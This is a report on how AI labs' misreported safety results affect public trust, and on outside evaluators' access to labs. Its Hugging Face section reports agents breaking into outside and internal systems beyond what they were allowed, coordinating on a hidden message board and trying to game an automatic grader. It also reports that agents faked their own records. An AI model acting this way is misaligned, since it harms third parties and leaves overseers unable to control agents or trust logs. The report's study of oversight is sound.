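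People doubt that scientists in any field admit their mistakes, and they rate AI scientists only slightly lower on this. The differences are larger on whether the scientists share people's values and whether their work has unintended consequences. So a belief that the field hides its errors doesn't seem to be the main reason people distrust AI scientists. A lab that left an error uncorrected would be doing roughly what many people already expected of scientists.

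Walter and colleagues found no significant change in overall views of AI science between the two rounds. Both rounds took place before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so the cases that began with Llama 4 can't have caused this distrust, though they may have added to it since.

AI scientists also include university researchers who have never worked for a lab, and people may trust the companies' executives less. In the February 2024 survey, 12% trusted AI scientists "a lot" or "a great deal" to act in the interest of people like them, compared with 5% for business leaders. Many people had no firm opinion, with 45% neither agreeing nor disagreeing that AI scientists are trustworthy.

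### How to find out

A fall in trust after a misreport is weak evidence that the misreport caused it, because nobody knows what trust would have been otherwise. Pollsters could estimate the effect better by asking comparable groups the same question just before and just after a disclosure. The Rutgers researchers may have done this by accident. They interviewed 5,154 people between July 5 and August 1, 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. If about half the interviews came before that date, comparing the two halves would probably detect a change of 4 points or more. But online surveys often fill some groups' quotas sooner than others', so the early and late respondents may not have been comparable. The question was also about confidence in AI, not in OpenAI.

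A better poll would measure trust in AI companies and, for comparison, in an industry that wasn't in the news. If trust in AI companies fell by 5 points in two weeks and trust in drug companies fell by 2, the disclosure might account for about 3 points of the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall, say from 30% to 27%, a pollster would need about 3,500 people in each round, more than in most of these polls.

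Even this design couldn't separate the effect of a bad incident from the effect of misreporting it, since the public often learns of both on the same day. An experiment could do so by having two groups read that OpenAI told California it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and telling only the second group that this was more than the company had announced. Any difference in trust beyond chance would come from the misreporting.

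Researchers could test a real correction in the same way, for example by showing all participants GPT-6 Astra's original HealthBench scores and telling half of them that OpenAI later corrected the scores. None of the polls described here used either design, so they can't show how much misreporting has lowered public trust in AI companies.

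## Does distrust spread to other labs and to safety research as a whole?

When one AI lab misreports a safety result, people may also trust its rivals less, even if the rivals did nothing wrong, or they may think better of the rivals by comparison. The closest evidence on which happens comes from biomedical research, the car industry, experiments on how people judge AI systems, and polls about AI brands.

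### Why a rival might lose trust or gain it

Misconduct can change trust in people or organisations that took no part in it, an effect called spillover. Trust can fall through generalisation, where people treat the offender's conduct as evidence about its group. If one lab hid a bad result because it was rushing to release a model, other labs in the same rush may have done so too. Contrast can instead raise trust in the offender's rivals, because they look better by comparison.

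Both can happen at once, as we can see by extending the earlier worked example. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI industry is well run, with 95% of labs careful, and a 10% chance that it is badly run, with only 45% careful. She is then 90% sure that any particular lab is careful, as before. Now she learns that lab A called a dangerous model safe. Such false reports are about five times as common in a badly run industry, so she raises her estimate of the chance that the industry is badly run from 10% to 37%. Her confidence that lab A is careful falls from 90% to 36%, and her confidence in lab B, which had no part in the false report, falls from 90% to about 77%.

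Suppose a scandal at lab A lowers a person's trust in both lab A and lab B. If she used to trust them equally and now rates lab B about 40 points higher, lab B could easily win lab A's customers despite losing some of her trust. A poll about trust and a study of sales might therefore give opposite answers about whether the scandal hurt lab B.

How much trust lab B loses after lab A's false report depends on how similar the labs seem to the reader. If she thought one lab's carefulness was unrelated to another's, the report wouldn't affect her trust in lab B. She would also need to tell the labs apart, because someone who remembers only that "an AI company" misreported a safety test will blame all of them.

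Lab B may also be able to show that it is different. Suppose it lets in an auditor who passes 95% of careful labs and 20% of unreliable ones. If lab B passes, the reader's confidence in it rises from 77% to 94%, higher than before the scandal. Without the scandal, the same audit would have raised it to 98%. A press release saying that lab B would never do such a thing would not raise the reader's confidence, because an unreliable lab could publish the same one.

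### What a retraction does to neighbouring research

Two of the economists who measured how a retraction affects the author's other papers had earlier studied how it affects other researchers' work. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues examined 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. They used keywords to find papers on the same narrow topics published before the retractions, and excluded any that shared an author with the retracted paper. They compared these with the papers printed just before and after them in the same journal issues.

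After a retraction, the related papers lost about 6% of their citations relative to the comparison papers, while the retracted papers lost 69%. The loss to related papers kept growing in later years.

The average hides large differences. The table covers retractions where the paper's results were no longer reliable.

| Related papers | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| The retraction was for deliberate deception | −7.8% |
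| It was unclear whether the authors meant to deceive | −8.0% |
| The retraction was for an honest mistake | About zero |
| The topic was among the most active | −14.4% |
| The topic was less active | −3.4% |
| The paper had cited the retracted one | −14.8% |
| The retracted paper had cited it | +6.1% |

Fraud hurt other researchers in the same area and honest mistakes did not, which suggests that a bug in one AI lab's marking script would do little harm to other labs. But outsiders often can't tell why a lab published a wrong number, so the cases where intent was unclear may be the closest match. The estimated loss in those cases was as large as for fraud, although there were only about 48 of them and the difference between them and honest mistakes could be due to chance.

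The last row of the table looks like contrast, because scientists who stayed with a topic after a retraction seem to have turned to the older work that the retracted paper had built on. AI safety research is a young and very active field, so by this evidence it has more to lose than most fields and less older work to turn to.

The number of new papers on the affected topics also fell, by about 27% relative to comparable topics, and NIH funding fell by about 74%. Joshua Krieger, one of the economists, told MIT News that fraud cases accounted for most of the lost citations and funding.

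Academics and company scientists both cut their citations of the retracted papers by about 73%. But academics' citations of the related papers fell by about 5%, while company scientists' fell by less than 1%. If academics had turned away because they learned the topic was a dead end, company scientists should have lost interest too. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that academics were partly protecting their reputations by avoiding a tainted subject, though they can't rule out the dead-end explanation.

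Such caution can set back useful research. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang fraudulently claimed in a paper that he had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the journal retracted the paper, some researchers left the field. In late 2007 a team at Harvard showed that some of the paper's lesser claims were useful.

### What happens to innocent colleagues

Distrust can also spread through personal ties. Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, studied scientists who had once worked with someone whom US investigators later found guilty of misconduct. None of these scientists had any connection to the misconduct. Afterwards, other researchers cited them 8–9% less than a control group. The controls had worked with equally eminent but honest researchers (Hussinger and Pellens, *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, Retraction Watch, 2017). Hussinger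 and Pellens consider the effect causal if the assumptions of their statistical models hold.

Readers penalised the innocent even though the investigators publish the names of the guilty. Hussinger and Pellens compare this to Hollywood's anti-communist blacklist, when actors were less likely to get film roles if they had merely worked with someone who was later blacklisted.

Each reader may still be acting sensibly, because a scientist can't check every result she builds on, and relying on a colleague's reputation takes less effort. But as a group, researchers end up ignoring a lot of valid, publicly funded work.

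### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

Companies that compete for customers resemble AI labs more closely than scientists do. In 2015 the public learned that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to produce lower emissions during official tests than on the road. Other German carmakers might have expected to gain Volkswagen's customers.

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the Volkswagen emissions scandal also hurt other German carmakers, lowering the value buyers placed on their vehicles by $2,057 on average and cutting their annual sales by 34.6%. The estimates come from comparing how sales changed for affected and unaffected carmakers, and from a model of what buyers are willing to pay. Nobody can observe what the companies would have sold without the scandal, so the estimates depend on how good those comparisons are.

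A loss this large suggests that many buyers judged other German carmakers by Volkswagen's conduct. An AI lab can't easily avoid being grouped with other labs either, since the public might group labs by country or think of them all as AI.

Buyers who suspected other German carmakers were partly right. In tests after the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found undisclosed emissions software in diesel vehicles made by Daimler, the owner of Mercedes-Benz. EPA's *U.S. Reaches $1.5 Billion Settlement with Daimler AG Over Emissions Cheating* (2020) describes the allegations, which covered more than 250,000 vans and cars. Daimler denied liability, according to Courthouse News. Some of the distrust of Daimler that could have seemed unfair in 2016 was therefore justified.

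The EPA could respond to the scandal better than car buyers could, because it could test the other vehicles. Similarly, one lab's misreport gives outside evaluators good reason to check the same kind of result at other labs, but much weaker reason to assume those results are false.

### One AI's misconduct and opinions of all AIs

People may be especially quick to generalise about AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with about 1,400 Americans. Some participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. Others read about one that downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to behave immorally.

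| Group that people rated | After the neutral story | After the misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The first experiment asked about assistants, and one assistant's misconduct lowered opinions of assistants of its kind by similar amounts whether it was an AI or a human. The second named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. Ezal's misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but had no clear effect on opinions of humanity when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AIs as much alike but know from experience that humans vary, though they didn't test this explanation.

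They also cite 13 earlier experiments on mistakes in government welfare programmes, by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants. In those experiments too, people generalised more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one human's failure to other humans.

The "double standard" is less harsh than it sounds, because even after reading about the AI's misconduct, people rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. They may have started with an unusually good opinion of AIs that one bad example could easily damage.

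The experiments are also about what an AI did, not what people at a company did, so they are more relevant to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face than to misreporting. If people think all AIs are alike, that attack could lower trust in Claude and Gemini as well. A false number in a system card is more like a carmaker's conduct, because people at the company are responsible for it.

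### Can the public tell AI companies apart?

An honest lab can benefit from contrast with other labs only if people know which lab it is. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults in March and April 2026. When asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

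Morning Consult, a polling company, asks people every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the company's American results for ten leading AI brands. Net trust is the percentage of people who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

| Brand | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 (points) | No opinion, March–April 2026 |
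|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | 47% |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | 73% |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | 68% |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | 44% |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | 64% |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | 32% |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | 68% |
| xAI | −5.5 | 80% |

Seven of the ten lost trust, and the average change was a fall of 1.4 points. Distrust spreading from one lab to others would produce a shared decline like this, but so would anything else that turned people against AI as a whole. Laughlin points to layoffs, deepfakes, and incidents involving privacy and mental health.

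The differences between brands don't match the known cases of misreporting very well. Meta lost 5 points in the year after the Llama 4 scores became a scandal, but Perplexity lost slightly more without any such scandal. Just before that year began, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised, yet Gemini gained more trust than any other brand. Perhaps few people heard about the missing report, or few cared.

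Results from other countries make it less likely that Gemini gained mainly because its rivals looked worse. In Brazil, Gemini's net trust rose by 29.3 points, while net trust in its biggest rival, ChatGPT, also rose, by 8.2 points. All these figures predate the incidents and disputes of summer 2026.

Attitudes to Anthropic show better signs of contrast. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it. Several people in the Slingshot Strategies poll praised Anthropic for refusing, and some treated the blacklisting as proof of its principles. Because the refusal hurt Anthropic, a less principled company would find it harder to imitate than a press release. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic reports its test results accurately, although people who admire its ethics may assume that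 it does. The pollsters also described the dispute in one of their questions, so much of the praise may have come from people who had just learned of it.

In May 2026 Axios ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th for reputation among 100 highly visible American brands. Republicans and Democrats differed by 1 point on Anthropic and 12 points on OpenAI. So at least some Americans distinguish between the two companies, but their politics affect how. A Democrat who already dislikes OpenAI may readily believe that it hid a bad test result, while a Republican may dismiss the same accusation as political. Anthropic's high rank probably reflects the views of a minority, since 73% of Americans had no opinion of the company in Morning Consult's polls.

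Most of the public, if they notice one lab's misreport, will probably blame AI companies in general. Researchers and business customers know the labs much better and can compare them, so an honest lab is more likely to gain their trust when another lab misreports.

### Safety researchers inside the labs

Honest safety staff are vulnerable to distrust when their own lab misreports something. The scientists in Hussinger and Pellens' study lost citations even though they had only worked with the offender in the past. Safety staff share an employer with the offender, and outsiders seldom know who at a lab wrote or approved a false statement.

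When colleagues commit misconduct, an institution's innocent staff can lose laboratories and funding as well as citations. After two papers from the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, were retracted for misconduct in 2014, half of the center's laboratories closed, merged or moved elsewhere, and its budget fell by 40%.

Hussinger and Pellens argue that this kind of guilt by association discourages whistleblowers. If a safety researcher reveals that her lab hid a bad result, readers may start to doubt her own honest papers. The anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires could help protect her from retaliation by her manager, but it can't stop readers from discounting everything her team has published. She would be better off if readers rewarded people who expose misconduct, but they could reward her only if they knew she had done it.

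### Academics and their funding

University researchers funded by a lab have a weaker tie to it than its employees do. The experiments with doctors had mixed results on whether readers discount company-funded research at all, but readers who had ignored the funding might well notice it after a scandal.

Misreporting by a lab could hurt even academics who have never taken a lab's money. In the retraction study, researchers lost citations merely for working on the same topic as a retracted paper. If a lab turned out to have faked its results on whether models deceive their developers, academics might avoid the topic for fear of looking naive, and government funders might spend their money elsewhere.

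Misreporting by an AI lab could also lead funders to spend more on independent testing. If a lab's test of a model turns out to be fraudulent, the danger it was meant to test for is as important as before, and someone else needs to test for it. Fraud in a stem cell paper, by contrast, makes a treatment look less promising, which gives funders a reason to spend less on it. The 74% fall in NIH money is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to grants for independent AI testing.

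### The charge that safety work is publicity

Some people go further and see all of the labs' safety work as advertising. They think labs publish reassuring results to make a model look safe to buy and alarming ones to make it look powerful.

Laughlin reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,048 American adults, only 13% agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products could do, though the other 87% include people with no view. In the same survey, 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. When Slingshot Strategies asked about Elon Musk's warnings, several people brought up the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

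A proven misreport would strengthen the charge that labs' safety work is insincere, because it would show that a lab had chosen what to publish based on something other than the evidence. But it would not show that the lab's other safety work was insincere, much less the work of other labs.

No published result could refute the broad charge that all safety research is publicity, since the charge explains good and bad results equally well. A lab gives better evidence of sincerity through actions that lose it money, such as delaying a profitable launch because of a failed test, which a lab interested only in publicity would want to avoid. Motives matter less when outsiders can repeat a test. A lab might publish a virology score purely for publicity, but the score could still be correct, and outsiders could check it.

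### When outsiders expose the misreport

Outsiders uncovered several of the problems, including OpenAI's changes to the Astra scores, Anthropic's miscounted survey answer and some of the labs' breakouts. Someone who hears about these cases might trust the labs less and outside researchers more.

This is plausible, and the 6.1% gain for older work after a retraction shows that researchers can turn from a discredited source to a sounder, related one. In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, Americans were far more willing to trust independent experts than AI companies. But the survey came before all three of those discoveries, so they can't have caused the difference. None of the studies here measured trust in the people who exposed a misreport.

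The public may also fail to distinguish outside safety researchers from the labs, especially since many people can't tell the labs from one another. Evaluators do in fact have some ties to the labs, which they depend on for access and sometimes for money. If a lab's safety claim proves false, an evaluator that endorsed it will look complicit. An evaluator that had publicly called the lab's evidence inadequate, as METR did with Anthropic's, would have a much better chance of gaining trust.

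## Do outside researchers go on working with a lab they no longer believe?

If an outside evaluator stops believing a lab, they can refuse to work with it, as some researchers have refused tobacco companies' money. But then the public may have to rely on the lab's own account of what its unreleased models did. If the evaluator stays, the lab can advertise the review as support for claims the evaluator had no way to check. The evidence on what researchers do comes from a handful of recent cases, most of them involving OpenAI.

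### The price of refusing and the price of staying

Suppose the invented lab has 40 logs of tests that went wrong, and 8 of them show its model deceiving the staff. An evaluator has time to read 10. If she picks them at random, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one case of deception. If the lab picks them, she may find none, and the lab can announce that an outside expert read 10 logs and saw no deception. That true statement could mislead people more than saying nothing would, because they would assume she had seen a fair sample.

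If an outside researcher refuses to read the 10 logs a lab offers her, she loses any chance of persuading it to share the other 30. The lab may also find a less demanding evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" between labs and evaluators, who have no uniform rules to appeal to.

Labs have also had a lot of say over what evaluators publish. OpenAI wrote in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. When METR evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

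METR (2026) disclosed those terms at the top of the post. Disclosure partly resolves the dilemma, because readers who know that a lab approved the text can take that into account.

### FrontierMath and Facebook

The mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath test couldn't choose whether to work with OpenAI, because they didn't know at the time about its funding and access. Some might have refused to help a company that would be reporting its own score on the test. Others might have asked Epoch to withhold more of the problems from OpenAI.

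Epoch later apologised for the secrecy. The complaint was that Epoch and OpenAI had withheld information from the contributors, not that a score was false. OpenAI still used the test afterwards, reporting a FrontierMath score for Astra.

Academics who study social media have had a similar problem. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics left out a large part of its American users. A researcher who analyses such data correctly can still publish a false result, and she then has to explain the company's error to her readers.

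Michael Wagner, an American professor, observed a separate collaboration between academics and Facebook's parent company, Meta, and called it "independence by permission". Researchers in that position can be rigorous and honest, but they depend on the company to tell them what data exists and to let them use it. Evaluators who work inside AI labs depend on those labs in much the same way.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

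The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of what outsiders can add to a lab's own account. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke in during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

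That first account left out a great deal. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, on August 5, OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. They also said that agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May, and that agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The third account came from outsiders on August 26. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, had examined the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another,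 but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

The outsiders also corrected a widespread mistake about the agents' motive. Most of the agents joined the attack to learn how an automatic marker worked so that they could trick it, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got their answers. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says its writer had believed since July that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers.

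The investigators also found clear evidence that agents had faked parts of their own records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, though all the fakes they saw were small tests. If agents get better at faking records, a lab could hand over every log it has and still unknowingly mislead an evaluator.

OpenAI's first account was incomplete, but nobody has shown that it was false. The company published it one day after learning that its agents were to blame. Its own inquiry was still unfinished when the outside investigators were on site in August, and both groups' understanding of the attack was still changing. OpenAI added to its account on August 5 and again on August 26, when it published a 37-page report and the investigators published their 91-page one. So OpenAI doesn't fit the pattern of a lab that learns more but doesn't update its earlier account.

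Even so, people who read only OpenAI's documents would have known less. Forlini noted that the company's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and all the sample messages staff had shown at Black Hat. Wijk and colleagues quoted many such messages and described the instructions, which told the agents to solve each task only in the intended way and warned that they would fail if they used another. The rule was hard to follow, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets could not be broken into that way.

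### Six days on site

OpenAI first gave the investigators two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. It invited them back for two days on August 5 and two more on August 15, after they had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

On the first two visits, the outside researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a little like the invented lab choosing which 10 logs to show. On the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message board, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had.

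To check whether anything large was missing, the investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked in their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Based on this, they believed that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the messages also came from OpenAI, so the check would not have detected a lab removing the same agents from both sets of data. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but an evaluator who no longer believed a lab would want to copy the data herself.

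The extra visits mattered because the investigators did not discover how hard the agents had worked to tamper with their records until their second-to-last day. If they had walked out in protest after the first two days, they would probably have missed it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The list did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were.

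OpenAI says agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and July 19, but the period under investigation ended on July 13. Platformer noted that the outside researchers could not look into this access and that OpenAI had said very little about it. This may be the most worrying part of the affair, and the public still has only OpenAI's account of it.

The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

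The three outside researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because the transcripts were far too long for them to read in six days. They did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran 5% of the agents they were studying. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

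OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some details of how the unreleased model had been trained and used, which it considered a trade secret. Those details might have helped explain the agents' behavior. In return, the investigators could state on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

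### Praise and pressure

Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI, writing that its staff had been forthcoming during a very busy period and that the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

Others criticized the report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called it "not exactly a complete study", citing the short visits and the reliance on AI for the analysis. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Some critics argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it. They also feared that METR's access to the next incident would depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

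The investigators admitted in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with the labs, and that they knew their report might discourage labs from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions on the seven questions.

The pressure described in the footnote would affect the report's emphasis and tone more than its numbers. Someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face would probably notice if 700 attacking agents were reported as 70, and the investigators had no motive to exaggerate. Readers can reasonably accept the counts, allow for the known gaps in the data, and give less weight to the praise.

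OpenAI has since benefited from the report, because it could point to independent scrutiny in its reply to California's lawsuit. That shows the risk of continuing to work with a lab, because the outside researchers had never examined some of what California complained about, such as OpenAI's safeguards. But the public was still better off with the report, because it put the scale of the attack on record, where the state, the press and other researchers could use it.

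### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also cited a significant breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI later told NPR that each of them had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees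 question the company's commitment to safety*.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was actually fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

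Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. The researchers' joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and then couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

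Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy, but an employer would publish much the same statement whether its reasons were good or bad. The researchers have reputations to protect too, and they may not know everything the company found. According to the blog thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of how the company had treated earlier critics. OpenAI's record is weak evidence of what these three people did.

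The dispute could still affect outside evaluators. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and relied on them to explain how the company had compiled the data. If staff think they could lose their jobs over such conversations, they may say as little as possible, and evaluators could learn much less even if they keep all their formal access. The three researchers warned in their letter that communications about the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

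No one has measured whether OpenAI's staff now say less. Few would probably admit it publicly, so their silence doesn't show whether it is happening. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It kept working with OpenAI, even though the company had just dismissed METR's main contact there, apparently in part over how he dealt with METR.

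### The promise of evaluators inside OpenAI

On September 12, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar promise. Embedded evaluation, as this is usually called, is appealing because evaluators who see how a lab works from day to day don't have to rely on what the lab chooses to send them.

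Both companies also said that evaluators should be free to publish their findings. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as October 5, the companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

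Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

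OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on November 16, the same day California sued it. They were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which tests how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models).

Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. If all six work full-time, they will spend about 500 working days on it, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

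The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its type to date. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and METR and OpenAI are still negotiating a second assessment. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

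Safety researchers quickly pointed out that ordinary employees have far more access than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, noted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee could not safely use this route to share a worry without her managers finding out.

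Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the work but objected that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The Midas Project has complained about this twice. An outsider with good access could probably settle much of the argument.

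OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its caution about trade secrets is understandable, since someone who knows how a leading lab trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor. But Altman already knew that when he made his promise in September. The agreements give outsiders more access than they had before, but less than he promised.

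Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. An evaluator that also earns money from selling a lab's products has less reason to stop trusting the lab, and more to lose by admitting that it has. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

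### People who left the labs, or urged others to

Some people inside the labs broke with them that autumn. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and pioneer of modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading labs.

Neither Robinson nor Bengio accused a lab of falsifying results. Robinson would have been well placed to notice if OpenAI had made up numbers in its safety reports, so the fact that he didn't publicly complain of this is some evidence that it didn't happen, though departing employees often have to keep secrets. Bengio's argument was about where people should work, and someone could accept it while believing every figure in every system card.

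Their departures would still matter to outsiders who rely on those figures. Suppose 10 people at the invented lab write its system card, and 4 would refuse to approve a misleading result. If those 4 resign in protest, the next card is more likely to be misleading, and evaluators lose the employees most willing to answer awkward questions. But if they stay, the lab can cite them as proof of its good intentions. Evaluators face the same dilemma, but employees also depend on the lab for their salaries.

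### The work went on, under new terms

No evaluator is known to have stopped working with OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack or the dismissals. METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside the company for a trial review of its monitoring system. The review began on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. They published a summary on October 22, about two weeks after the dismissals became public, and METR signed its new agreement in November.

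But the terms changed from one project to the next. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* is the source for the terms of the monitoring review.

| Work with OpenAI in 2026 | What outsiders could see | Limits on what they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw reasoning, by remote access | OpenAI had to approve the post |
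| Monitoring review, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort, for three weeks | A broad summary of a 61-page report; evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages; talks with nine researchers over six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information; investigators could say whether anything important was missing |
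| Apollo Research, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI can have confidential information redacted; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
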